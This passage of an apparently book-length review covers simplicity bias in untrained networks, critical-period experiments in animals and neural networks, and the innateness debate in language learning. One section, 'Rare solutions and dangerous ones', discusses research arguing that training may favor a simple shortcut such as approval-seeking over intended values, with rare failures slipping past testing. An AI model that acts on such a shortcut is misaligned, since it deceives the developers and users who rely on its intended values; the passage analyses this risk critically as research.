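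They wrote each function as a string of 128 zeros and ones and estimated its complexity with the Lempel-Ziv measure, which roughly counts the new patterns that turn up as one reads along the string. A string of zeros scores low and a random string scores high. All the functions that appeared often had low complexity. This agrees with a bound from information theory,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−(A·K(f) + B))

where P(f) is the probability of drawing function f, K(f) is its complexity, and A and B are constants for the network. If A = 1, ten more bits of complexity lower the ceiling about a thousandfold. Because this is only a ceiling, a complex function cannot be common but a simple one can be rare. XOR has a very short description, and the threshold neuron still never computes it.

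In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues considered whether the result might depend on the Lempel-Ziv measure. They reviewed evidence from other measures, such as how often a function's output changes when one input changes. Direct calculations on simplified networks also showed a preference for functions whose outputs are nearly all 0 or nearly all 1, as in the first column of the table. All these approaches pointed to the same bias. The results are good evidence about networks with a handful of yes-or-no inputs, but nobody can list the functions of a language model in this way.

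In 2022 Iain Johnston, Ard Louis and colleagues argued that biology has a similar bias, in which random mutations produce simple and symmetrical structures more often than complex ones. According to the summary in *Optima and Simplicity in Nature* (2022), their reason is that a simple shape takes less information to specify in DNA. Louis also worked on both network studies, so the two findings are applications of one theory rather than independent discoveries. Still, the resemblance is closer than most in this field, because in both cases many settings (genomes or weights) produce the same outcome, and outcomes with more settings arise more often. Alberch had drawn a diagram of a similar idea, in which a form that occupies a larger area of the space of developmental settings is also more stable.

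*Optima and Simplicity in Nature* offers a rival explanation for simple forms. Physical problems often have simple best solutions. A drop becomes a sphere, for example, because a sphere has the least surface for its volume. Selection could therefore favor simple forms even if mutation were not biased toward them. Similarly, a trained network may compute a simple function because its data follow a simple rule. But Valle-Pérez and colleagues measured a bias toward simple functions in untrained networks, so training data cannot explain that bias.

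### Architecture, starting weights or gradient descent?

They had not been trained by gradient descent either, so it cannot have caused that bias. The remaining candidates are the architecture and the distribution of the random weights, which interact.

Mingard and colleagues found that the preference for simple functions broadly holds across a wide range of starting weights. They also proved that it disappears in the fully chaotic limit. In a chaotic network, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until similar inputs get unrelated outputs. In the limit, every function is equally likely, so a network drawn at random from those that fit the training examples would do no better than chance on new ones.

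The sine neuron in the table shows that the bias can depend on the activation function (the fixed function that a neuron applies to its sum) and the size of the weights together. This neuron outputs 1 when the sine of b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive. With weights between −1 and 1, the sum stays between −3 and 3, where the sine has the same sign as the sum, so the sine neuron behaves exactly like the threshold neuron. When the weights are very large, the sum passes through many cycles of the sine, and XOR becomes as common as "always 0". Increasing all the weights by the same factor doesn't affect the threshold neuron, because the sign of the sum stays the same.

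How often random weights produce each function affects what a network learns, even without gradients. Suppose training consists of drawing random weights until a neuron fits three examples, in which the output is 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both OR and XOR fit these examples, but OR gives 1 for (1, 1) and XOR gives 0. The threshold neuron always outputs 1 for (1, 1) because it cannot compute XOR. The sine neuron with large weights outputs 0 two times out of three because its random weights produce XOR twice as often as OR.

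Gradient descent can add its own bias. Suppose the output is 0 in all three examples. Of the random threshold neurons that fit them, 13 out of 14 (93%) also answer 0 for (1, 1), and the rest compute AND. To use gradient descent, replace the threshold with the usual smooth curve from 0 to 1. Because every example has output 0, each step lowers b and both weights, and with enough training the answer for (1, 1) becomes 0 whatever the starting weights. Most of the bias was therefore present before training, and gradient descent added the last 7%. The proportions could be different in a large network, where they are hard to measure because random draws rarely fit the examples. If every function were equally likely, only about one draw in a million would fit even 20 yes-or-no examples. A bias toward simple functions makes a fit more likely only if the examples follow a simple rule.

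The comparison with evolution is also weaker here. Mutations arise whether or not they are useful, and selection then sorts them. Gradient descent calculates each change from the loss, so it generates and selects variation in a single process. Random draws artificially separate generation from selection, which makes them useful for measuring a constraint but a poor description of training.

### Rare solutions and dangerous ones

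If a researcher drew the threshold neuron's weights 50 times, there is about a 35% chance that none of the draws would produce AND. None would ever produce XOR, because a threshold neuron cannot compute it. A count of zero therefore can't distinguish a rare outcome from an impossible one. If an outcome never appears in N independent runs, its probability could still be as high as about 3/N, which is 3% for 100 runs. Showing that an outcome is impossible takes a proof like the one for XOR.

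An outcome that is improbable under one set of data may be common under another, so enough of the right data can overcome a bias, much as steady selection can. In Wang and Murfet's parentheses experiment, changing the training examples eliminated the nesting solution. Among random threshold neurons, 2.1% compute AND, but if the examples include all four input pairs for AND, every neuron that fits them computes it.

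*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI safety. Developers try to give a model good values by choosing its training data. Suppose the data amount to thousands of pages of rules and exceptions, and the intended behavior fits them best. A much simpler shortcut may still follow the rules in most cases. The free-energy formula described earlier implies that a Bayesian learner gives the shortcut more weight than the intended behavior until it has seen enough data.

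How much data that takes depends on how often the shortcut fails. In the earlier example, the switch to the complex solution came at about 4,170 samples. If the shortcut fails so rarely that the difference in loss is 100 times smaller, the switch comes at about 670,000. Ordinary testing is also most likely to miss rare failures. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that compressing a finished model to run on a phone or a robot tends to trade some accuracy for lower complexity, which could make the problem worse.

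The paper presents its argument as a proof of concept that training could prefer a dangerous solution, and it acknowledges that gradient descent is not Bayesian learning. Its main experimental support comes from Carroll and colleagues, who found that small transformers first approached a simple solution and then moved to a more complex one with lower loss. In their experiments, however, the simple solution was a general method and the complex one was memorization, so a preference for simplicity favored what most developers would want.

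The argument also assumes that the dangerous solution is the simpler one for the network. A person can describe "do whatever earns approval" in fewer words than a code of ethics, but a function with a short description can still be hard for a network to find, as XOR shows. A language model that has already learned a lot about human values from its training text might need only a small change to act on them. Nobody has measured the complexity of either solution in a large model.

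A researcher could test a small version of the claim by training some networks to use a known shortcut and others to use the intended solution, then measuring the loss and LLC of each on a mixture of data in which the shortcut occasionally fails. The formula would then predict how much of that data new networks need before they use the intended solution instead of the shortcut. If the actual amount were very different, or did not grow as the failures became rarer, the Bayesian argument would be a poor guide to which solution gradient descent finds.

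## Testing for critical periods

A critical period limits when training can reach the outcomes that developmental constraints allow. During such a period, experience or its absence has effects that later experience cannot fully undo. The idea draws heavily on experiments on kittens' eyesight. If training runs have critical periods, bad data early in a run could do harm that later good data cannot repair.

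### Kittens with one eye closed

In the early 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed shut one eye in newborn kittens. *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* (Voss, 2013) reports that after at least a month, more than 98% of the neurons they recorded in the primary visual cortex did not respond to that eye. *Against cortical reorganisation* describes how, once the eye was opened, the kittens saw very poorly with it and were clumsy.

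Later experiments showed that kittens' susceptibility begins early in the fourth week of life, stays high for about three weeks and then declines until the end of the third month. During this time, closing one eye for only three or four days causes a lasting loss. In adult cats, even a very long closure has little or no effect.

Closing both eyes from birth did less damage than closing one, and more than half of the cells still responded to both eyes. Hubel and Wiesel concluded that the two eyes compete for cells, and that a closed eye loses its connections mainly because the open eye takes them over.

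Voss distinguishes critical periods from sensitive periods, in which experience has unusually strong effects that need not be permanent. Some machine learning researchers use "critical period" more loosely. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) applies it to the early epochs in which resource-intensive training techniques help most, and reduces the resources needed for training by up to 2.5 times by using those techniques only then. This saving is useful, but it doesn't show that a bad start would permanently impair a network.

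### A clock or entrenched learning

One explanation of critical periods is that a biological clock reduces the brain's plasticity, its capacity to change, as the brain matures. The main evidence concerns neurons that use a chemical called GABA to inhibit their neighbors. Closing one eye does not have its usual effect in mice that lack a gene involved in GABA signaling, but *From Resilience to Vulnerability* reports that a drug that strengthens inhibition restores the effect. The drug also makes the critical period start earlier in younger mice. *Parvalbumin-Positive Interneurons Regulate Cortical Sensory Plasticity in Adulthood and Development* reports that the period also ends early if inhibition matures too early.

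The other explanation is entrenchment, in which learning makes later change harder. In *A Critical Look at Critical Periods*, Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2025) favor a version of this for the end of the period, in which visual experience gradually removes receptors that certain synapses need to change. They also doubt that maturing inhibition starts the period. Researchers have reopened it in adult mice by transplanting immature inhibitory neurons, and the new period began about 34 days later, when the cells reached the age at which a mouse's own cells supposedly start it. But Gorzek and Trachtenberg suggest that closing an eye temporarily weakens the inhibition from the transplanted cells, which lets other connections change.

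Age and experience are hard to separate in animals because they increase together. A neural network does not mature, so researchers can use one to test whether learning alone can produce a critical period.

### Blurring the early images

The basic experiment has five steps:

1. Train a control network on normal data.
2. Train other networks in the same way, but impose a deficit, such as blurred images, for part of the run.
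3. Vary when the deficit begins and how long it lasts.
4. Restore normal data and train every network until it stops improving.
5. Compare the final networks with the control.

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, ran this experiment on a network that sorted 32 by 32 pixel photographs into ten classes. To imitate a cataract, they shrank each image to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarged it again. Each network then trained on normal images for 160 epochs. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was up to three times the control's. A 40-epoch blur did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, and little or none when it began later in training.

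The type of deficit also mattered. Networks recovered fully from a period of upside-down images or shuffled labels. Replacing the images with random noise did less harm than blurring them, probably because a network learns nothing from noise but learns from blurred images to expect no fine detail. Similarly, rearing animals in the dark can lengthen their critical period, which is hard to explain if its timing depends only on age.

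To see what changed inside the network, Achille and colleagues measured the Fisher information, which is high when small changes to the weights greatly alter the network's predictions. They summarized it as

tr F = average of ‖∇ log p(y|x)‖²

where p(y|x) is the probability the network gives to label y for image x, with y drawn from the network's own predictions. This quantity rose early in training and then fell, and sensitivity to blur followed much the same curve. In networks with blurred images, the highest layers came to dominate. If the blur lasted until epoch 100, the middle layers remained underdeveloped even after normal training.

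### A clock in the training schedule

These networks did have a kind of clock, because Achille and colleagues multiplied the learning rate by 0.97 after every epoch. A network whose blur ended at epoch 60 began its normal training at only 16% of the original rate. More epochs could hardly make up for this, since continuing forever after the 160 normal epochs would add less than 1% to the sum of the learning rates over those 160 epochs. The schedule may also help explain why late deficits were harmless, since by epoch 100 the rate had fallen below 5% of its starting value and the weights could change very little.

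Achille and colleagues also found a critical period with a constant learning rate, over a longer time scale. But that rate was 0.001, a fiftieth of the usual starting rate, so large changes to the weights were difficult throughout the run.

Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment but reset the learning rate to its initial value when the deficit ended, which almost closed the gap. For networks whose early training was impaired in another way, by starting on only 1,000 of the images, the reset closed the gap completely. Higher restart rates gave better results. Restarting at 0.001 made the damage worse when the deficit had ended at epoch 20 or 40, because the ordinary schedule would still have used a much higher rate at that point.

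So most of the apparently permanent damage was reversible. But the schedule cannot be the only cause, because the networks trained on upside-down images had the same schedule and recovered. The networks trained on blurred images learned something that was hard to undo at a low learning rate.

Pawlak also degraded the images of only some classes. The final networks confused those classes with the others even when overall accuracy remained high, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy could miss the damage.

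### Competition between two pathways

In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) used the simplified networks whose learning curves Saxe and colleagues had calculated. They kept the learning rate constant, so no learning-rate schedule distinguished early training from late training. Each network had two parallel pathways, like two eyes. Temporarily blocking one pathway stops its weights from changing.

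Let u_A and u_B be how much of a pattern of strength s each pathway has learned. If each pathway has two layers with equal weights, then

du_A/dt = 2u_A(s − u_A − u_B)/T

and the equation for B is the same with A and B exchanged. The pathways share the error s − u_A − u_B, but each learns in proportion to what it already has. The ratio between them therefore stays constant while both are learning.

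For example, if s = 1, both pathways start at 0.01, and B is blocked until A reaches 0.5, then A is 50 times as large as B when the block ends. That ratio stays constant, so they finish at about 0.98 and 0.02. With one layer per pathway, both would grow at the same speed once B was free, and B would finish at 0.255. With three layers, B would finish at only 0.012. Depth therefore makes a temporary disadvantage more lasting. If the block comes after the pathways have learned the pattern, the error is already zero and the block changes nothing. The critical period therefore ends even though T, which sets the speed of learning, never changes.

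Kleinman and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with four layers per pathway. When they blocked B for the first 150 epochs, A learned every pattern. A block that started at epoch 400 affected only the patterns the network had not yet learned, and one that started at epoch 750 had almost no effect. When they blocked B at first and permanently removed one pattern from A, B later learned only that pattern. R. W. Guillery found something similar in animals in 1972. A closed eye kept its connections only where the open eye had a damaged patch of retina.

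The complete network still produced the right output in all these simulations. The loss would appear only if someone tested B alone, much as a kitten's blindness in a reopened eye is obvious only when it has to use that eye.

In a second task, early training could harm the whole network's performance. The network had to fill in a 100-by-100 table of numbers from 2,000 known entries. Five underlying patterns generated the table, but the network first trained on a different table generated by ten. If it trained too long on that first table, it kept too many patterns and filled in the gaps less accurately, even after another 30,000 epochs. The effect disappeared with 4,000 known entries, so early learning did permanent damage in this task only when the later data left several solutions open.

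More realistic networks may recover less fully from early deficits. In *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022) gave one pathway of an image classifier blurred images and the other normal ones. If the deficit lasted long enough, accuracy remained lower even after 180 epochs of normal training, and the final units still responded only to the pathway that had never received blurred images. Networks that also had to reconstruct one input from the other were much more resilient.

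### Learning a second language

People who begin a second language after childhood usually learn it less well. Adults who stop hearing their first language rarely forget it, whereas young children can lose it completely. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) tested for both effects in two kinds of small language model, GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

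In the main experiment, each model was trained on 600 million tokens of English and 600 million of German or Finnish, going through each set six times. Some models alternated between the languages from the start, while others finished one before beginning the other. The late learners of English did as well as the early learners or slightly better. When English came first, the models forgot nearly all of it after switching to the other language. Training eight times as long on each language did not prevent this.

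Both human effects appeared when the researchers artificially reduced plasticity. After training the models on the first language, they penalized changes to the weights that mattered most for it, as measured by Fisher information. The models then remembered more of the first language and learned the second less well.

Two features of the design favored the late learners. They began the second language with a new optimizer, which may have restored their plasticity as Pawlak's reset did. They could also overwrite the first language, while early learners had to maintain both. When late learners kept practicing their first language, this hurt GPT-2's English but helped RoBERTa's. The experiment still counts against the claim that every successful learner develops human-like critical periods, but, as Constantinescu and colleagues acknowledge, it provides only weak evidence for a clock in children.

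Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025), in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, tested HuBERT, a speech model that learns from recordings without transcripts. They used recordings of parents talking to young children in English, Japanese and French. They trained the model for between 5,000 and 120,000 steps on its first language and then for 120,000 on its second. One test item checked whether the model's internal response to "dig" was closer to its response to another speaker's "dig" than to its response to "dog".

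Models that started English later generally distinguished its sounds at least as well as models that started earlier. Models that had trained longer on English as a first language forgot more of it after switching to another language. Humans show the opposite pattern in both cases.

All the late learners did worse than models trained only on English, even with the same number of training steps on English. But HuBERT learns by predicting labels that an earlier model generates, and the late learners' labels came from a model trained on their first language. Poor labels might explain why the late learners did worse, and better labels from longer-trained models might explain why a later start helped.

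### Traces of a forgotten language

International adoptees can lose all conscious knowledge of their birth language and still relearn its sounds unusually fast. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, reproduced this in speech recognition models. In one case, they trained models on German for 8,400 updates, switched them abruptly to French, and did not let the learning rate decline. Within 4,000 updates, accuracy on German fell to 25.9%, about the same as when the model received the wrong recordings. French accuracy eventually reached 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for models trained only on French.

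The model retained traces of German in the lowest four of the 12 layers that process sound, where its responses to German speech remained closer to a German model's than a French-only model's responses were. When it trained on German again, it reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only models. It also needed 12.8% fewer steps than models that had started with English, so most of the advantage came from having learned German specifically, not just from having learned an earlier language. Replacing the lowest layers with those of a French-only model reduced the advantage more than replacing other layers did.

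This is good evidence that early learning can persist even when no developmental schedule protects it. Plantinga and colleagues suggest that low layers are hard to revise because all the layers above depend on them. But the German training always came first, so the experiment does not show that its timing mattered. A researcher could test this by giving other models the same amount of German halfway through their French training and checking whether it has a weaker lasting effect.

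### Delaying grammar

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) interfered with the internal structure of BERT instead of its data. BERT learns by filling in missing words. Around 20,000 to 30,000 steps into training, some of its attention heads abruptly specialize in grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. Soon afterward, the model gets much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

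The researchers added a penalty to the loss for attention between grammatically related words, and removed it at different times. For comparison, they also trained models with a reward for such attention:

| Treatment | Loss at step 100,000 | Grammar accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 74% |
| Penalty for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |
| Penalty throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Reward throughout | 2.39 | 74% |

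The short penalty made the model slightly better, though the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Under the penalty, the model learned another way to lower its loss at about step 6,000. Removing the penalty well before this point caused the grammatical heads to form earlier than usual. If it was removed well afterward, the usual jump never occurred. Removing it while the model was making this change produced the worst models.

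Of the language experiments, this one comes closest to showing a critical period. The learning rate was still rising at step 6,000, so a declining learning rate did not cause the window to close. The results were similar when Chen and colleagues compared models 50,000 steps after removing the penalty, so the late group did not do worse simply because it had less time to recover. But a very slow recovery could take longer than 50,000 steps, and each treatment had only three seeds.

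### Ruling out other causes

For neural networks, the evidence favors entrenchment. The pathway simulations, the traces of German and BERT's missing grammatical heads all show early learning shaping later learning without a declining learning rate. But the effects are often reversible, and a training schedule can make them look permanent. A lasting effect of early experience is therefore not enough to prove that kittens or children have a biological clock, though these results don't rule one out.

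Anyone who sees such an effect in a training run should check for three confounds:

- **Learning rate:** Repeat the experiment with a constant rate that is high enough for learning, and with a reset after the deficit. The control needs the same reset, because it might improve too.
- **Amount of training:** In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026), language models ended with a higher English loss if the first half of their training was in code, mathematics, German or Finnish. But only the first half differed, so the models that started with English also saw more of it. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) avoids this problem by matching the amounts. Abstract data improved later question answering if it came before ordinary text but not if it came after, even at the best learning rate tested.
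- **Slow recovery:** Keep training and measure the gap several times. Suppose a network is 4 percentage points behind the control after 100 normal epochs, 2 points behind after 200 and 1 point behind after 400. It is recovering, and an experiment that ended at epoch 100 would have mistaken a delay for permanent damage. A gap that stays near 4 points is better evidence of a critical period, provided that the learning rate is still high enough for the network to change.

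## Separating what is built in from what is learned

Critical periods concern the timing of experience. There is also an older dispute, mostly about children, over how much must be built in before experience begins. Neural networks now provide evidence in this dispute because researchers can train two networks on the same data and change only what they start with.

### What "innate" might mean

People often explain Noam Chomsky's poverty-of-the-stimulus argument with English questions. "The dog is hungry" becomes "Is the dog hungry?" A child could conclude that the first "is" moves to the front, or that the "is" of the main clause does. The two rules give different results only for sentences like "The dog that is barking is hungry", which the first rule turns into "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Chomsky held that children rarely hear sentences that would show which rule is right, yet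 they don't make this mistake. He concluded that something in the child must favor rules based on sentence structure, and he called this inborn endowment Universal Grammar.

Critics dispute how rare the decisive sentences are and argue that the preference could come from general habits of learning, without inborn knowledge of language. Experiments with neural networks have had mixed results. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) describes recurrent networks that learned the word-order rule from such data, and later language models that learned the structural rule from the same dataset because they had a different training objective. Neither kind of network started with a grammar, but the training objective, which was chosen before training, still affected which rule it learned.

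In *Rethinking Innateness* (1996), Jeffrey Elman, Elizabeth Bates and colleagues divided innateness into three kinds. Innate representations are connection strengths that already encode knowledge. Innate architecture covers the types of neurons and how they connect. Innate timing sets when developmental events happen. Elman and colleagues doubted that the cortex has detailed innate representations for something like grammar, and argued that architecture and timing, combined with experience, could reliably lead children to the same knowledge.

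The philosopher André Ariew proposed that a trait is innate to the extent that it is canalized against differences in the environment. Some birds develop their species' normal song even if they never hear it, so by this standard their song is innate. Paul Griffiths and Edouard Machery rejected the proposal. They argued that people use "innate" for traits that are hard to change, for traits typical of a species and for traits that serve a biological purpose, and that a trait often has some of these properties without the others. For example, almost everyone comes to believe that water is wet, whatever their upbringing, but they learn it. It is therefore safer to say which property "innate" refers to.

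### What a network has before it learns

A network has several possible counterparts to an innate endowment:

| Candidate | What it includes | How to vary it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Kinds of layers and connections | Train different designs on the same data |
| Starting weights | Random or specially prepared values | Keep the design and data, and change the values |
| Learning rule and objective | How errors change the weights, and what counts as an error | Keep everything else, and change the rule or the loss |
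| Timing | Order of the data and the learning-rate schedule | Reorder the same data, or change the schedule |
| All of pretraining | Everything in a finished language model | Give models with different pretraining the same new task |

What counts as built in depends on which part of training corresponds to a lifetime. If pretraining stands for evolution, the lifetime is any learning that comes afterward. That mapping works badly for language, because a pretrained model can already produce English, which babies have to learn. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) takes nearly the opposite approach. Its networks inherit a compact learning rule and acquire their weights by using it.

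### A genome too small for a wiring list

The size of the genome limits how much an animal can inherit. The human genome has about 3.2 billion base pairs, according to *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024). Each is one of four letters and so carries at most two bits, so the genome holds at most 6.4 billion bits, or 800 megabytes. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses. Even at one bit per synapse, the conservative estimate that *Lost in translation* uses, describing them would take about 16,000 times what the genome can hold. A full wiring list would also have to identify the neuron at the far end of each synapse. Picking one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so the list would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, nearly 600,000 times the genome's capacity.

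Real wiring is far more regular than an arbitrary list of connections. *Constructive connectomics* estimates that a naive table of a mouse's connections would fill about 10 terabytes, but adds that this figure overstates the information needed, because such a table allows for far too many possible brains. A rule like "connect to your nearest neighbors in the next layer" takes few bits and can specify billions of synapses. The genome is too small to list every connection, so it must contain rules for wiring, but this doesn't show that learning has to supply the rest.

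*A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) concludes that most animal behavior is encoded in the genome rather than produced by clever learning algorithms. In this view, the rules for wiring the brain pass through a "genomic bottleneck" that leaves animals with brains prepared to learn quickly.

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested whether such compression can preserve an ability. They used a small "genomic" network to generate the weights of a larger one. The small network receives labels for the sending and receiving neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. For example, a layer connecting 784 inputs to 800 units has 627,200 weights. If each label has 10 bits, a genomic network with 30 hidden units needs 661 numbers to generate them all, about 950 times fewer.

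Shuvaev and colleagues compressed several standard networks by orders of magnitude into compact instructions for generating their weights. The generated networks could perform almost as well as fully trained ones before any training of their own. The generated weights also helped networks learn new tasks on complex problems, but not on simple ones. These results support the nativist side by weakening the objection that the genome is too small to encode innate representations. However, the compact instructions were found by gradient descent, which evolution cannot use.

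### A prior in the starting weights

McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, changed only the starting weights. Their study appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025. They wanted a network that favors simple rules, so they began with a program that writes definitions of artificial languages and produces short definitions more often than long ones. One such language consists of AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. They then prepared the weights by meta-learning:

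1. Draw a language from the program, and sample some training strings and some test strings.
2. Copy the network and train the copy on the training strings.
3. Measure the copy's errors on the test strings.
4. Adjust the original network's weights so that its next copy would learn this language better.
5. Repeat with many other languages.

The result is a set of starting weights from which the network learns such languages quickly. McCoy and Griffiths tested the network on 56 languages it had not seen. An ordinary network with the same architecture needed about ten times as many examples to match a Bayesian program built for this task, while the prepared network came close to the program's efficiency.

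The advantage mostly disappeared when the networks learned English from 8.5 million words of parents' speech to children. The prepared network reached a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better) of 19.67, compared with 19.75 for the ordinary one. The built-in preference mattered most when there was little data. With a smaller network and a thirty-second of the text, the perplexities were 51.2 and 57.4. The prepared network was also better at sentences that repeat a structure, as in "the book on the chair in the room".

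*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that these weights are a good starting point but not a prior. A Bayesian prior influences the learner throughout learning, whereas nothing in the network's loss keeps it near its starting weights. McCoy and Griffiths trained the network on each language for only 6 to 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues continued to about 55 passes, the network overfitted, and its predictions for new strings got worse.

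They also tested a language in which some number of A's precedes the same number of B's. After 1,000 examples, the network predicted the end of the string correctly for up to 38 A's and failed on longer strings. The Bayesian program had learned the rule and would succeed at any length. The original score could not reveal this failure because it considered only the 25 most common strings, and strings with more than 38 A's make up only about one in five million. The longest training string had 16 A's, so the network did extrapolate some way, but it had not learned to count. The experiment is good evidence that starting weights can speed up learning, but poor evidence that they can preserve a symbolic rule through continued training.

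### Brackets and logic before language

A simpler way to prepare the weights is pre-pretraining, which means training a network briefly on artificial data before training it on natural language. *Injecting structural hints* (2023) used this method to give a network one structural principle at a time and test how each affected its learning of English, Japanese and Basque.

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, got their best results by first training models on strings of brackets in which every opening bracket has a partner but pairs may cross, as in ([)]. A model with a billion weights then reached its usual loss with 33% fewer tokens, including the brackets. Training first on random strings made the result worse, so the benefit depended on structure. Hu and colleagues proposed that the brackets teach a bias toward the hierarchical structure of language, which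 would be something like a learned substitute for part of Universal Grammar.

Later work suggests that bracket training teaches a more general skill than grammar. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tested models with up to 7 billion weights and training runs of up to 100 billion tokens. Bracket training still improved scores on reading, science and commonsense questions in most settings, and at 3 billion weights it saved at least 21 billion tokens. The gains did not consistently come with better grammar judgments, and they appeared only with artificial tasks that improved the retrieval of earlier text.

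In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) traced a similar head start to particular parts of a network. They trained "donor" networks on various kinds of data, replaced everything tied to the donor's vocabulary, and trained the rest on English. After 10 million words of English, the best English donor had reduced perplexity by 45% compared with a random start. Turkish and German donors reduced it by 37% and 35%, so most of the benefit did not come from knowledge of English. The donor trained on brackets reduced it by only 11%.

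The natural-language donors had formed an induction circuit, which combines the previous-token heads and induction heads described earlier. Fittschen and colleagues copied six of these heads and the first layer from an English donor into a random network. After 30 million words, it had 79% of the donor's advantage, compared with 37% when they copied the first layer and six random heads. They then wrote a circuit by hand, using a few measurements of the donor but none of its weights:

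| Starting weights | Median perplexity after 30 million words |
|---|---|
| Random | 88.4 |
| Full English donor | 70.9 |
| Random, plus the handmade circuit | 70.5 |

The handmade circuit is an innate representation in Elman's sense, and it clearly helps. But networks that started with random weights formed their own induction heads after 15 to 30 million words, and most of the donors' advantage then disappeared. The definition of "innate" matters here because the circuit is canalized across languages, forming in networks that learn English, German or Turkish, even though an ordinary network has to learn it.

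Researchers agree less about whether pre-pretraining is worthwhile. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) found that it never beat training only on natural language with the same amount of compute, even when the natural-language training had to repeat the same 100 million tokens. When pre-pretraining was given extra compute, it helped with 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but not with a billion. They also reproduced an earlier 5.4% improvement in perplexity, then eliminated it by choosing better random starting values for the token representations. Some reported benefits of a structured start may therefore come from comparing it with poorly chosen random values.

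Yamaguchi and colleagues measured scores on question-answering tasks rather than loss, which may explain part of the disagreement. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) found a similar split between the two measures in a model first trained (pre-pretrained) on steps of formal logical proofs. After about 100 billion tokens of text, its perplexity was only 1% lower than an ordinary model's, but it averaged 87.4% on 17 small language tasks, compared with 77.3%. However, they kept only tasks on which at least one pre-pretrained model had reached 80%. This excluded any task that only the ordinary model mastered, so the ten-point gap may be too large.

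### Languages that no child could learn

If children are born with Universal Grammar, some languages should be impossible for them to learn. Linguists' usual examples are languages with rules that count words, such as a rule that puts a verb's ending four words after the verb. Chomsky and others claimed that language models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones, and that the models therefore reveal nothing about the human capacity for language.

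In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the claim that language models learn impossible human languages as easily as possible ones. They trained GPT-2 on English and on altered versions of it, in which they shuffled the words, reversed them, or moved verb endings a fixed distance past the verb. They trained with five random seeds for each language, and the altered versions always had higher perplexity than the matching control. The gap was large for random shuffles and very small for displaced verb endings. The models did learn to predict the displaced endings, but less well than endings next to the verb. Kallini and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 has a bias toward information locality, meaning that it learns more easily when words that help predict each other are close together.

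Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, pointed out that distance could explain the difference, because the ending stood next to the verb in the control but farther away in the impossible language. Linguists make the narrower claim that people accept distant relationships based on phrases but not ones based on counting. A fair control would put the ending at a similar distance but let a phrase determine its position, for example by placing it after the verb's object, however long that is.

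The result also varies with the language. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) made 54 comparisons across nine languages. GPT-2 learned the real language more easily in 28 of them, about as many as expected by chance. Unlike Kallini and colleagues, they did not gradually raise the learning rate at the start of training, and they prepared the text differently. They reasonably argue that a sound measure should give the same result despite such changes, but this counts against drawing strong conclusions from either study.

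In *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of distance by using artificial languages in which the most recent tokens don't help predict the next one. They varied the number of uninformative tokens from one to eight and matched each language with a control made of the same pieces in a different order. GPT-2 came within 1% of the lowest possible loss on all of them, but it learned more slowly as the distance grew. Its locality bias therefore affected how quickly it learned but not what it could learn, at least in languages this simple.

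These experiments don't strongly support either side. They contradict the claim that language models have no preferences among languages, but the preference they best support, for short distances, is much weaker than Universal Grammar. The human evidence is also less clear than the word "impossible" suggests. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2003 experiment in which people learned an "impossible" version of Italian about as accurately and quickly as real Italian. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) adds that linguists still lack a solid theory of which languages are impossible.

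### Chicks raised with one object

Chicks walk on their first day and need no parents, so researchers can control everything a chick sees, which nobody can do with a child. Justin Wood's laboratory hatches chicks in darkness and raises each one alone in a white chamber whose screens show a virtual object. The researchers later test whether the chick recognizes the object from new angles.

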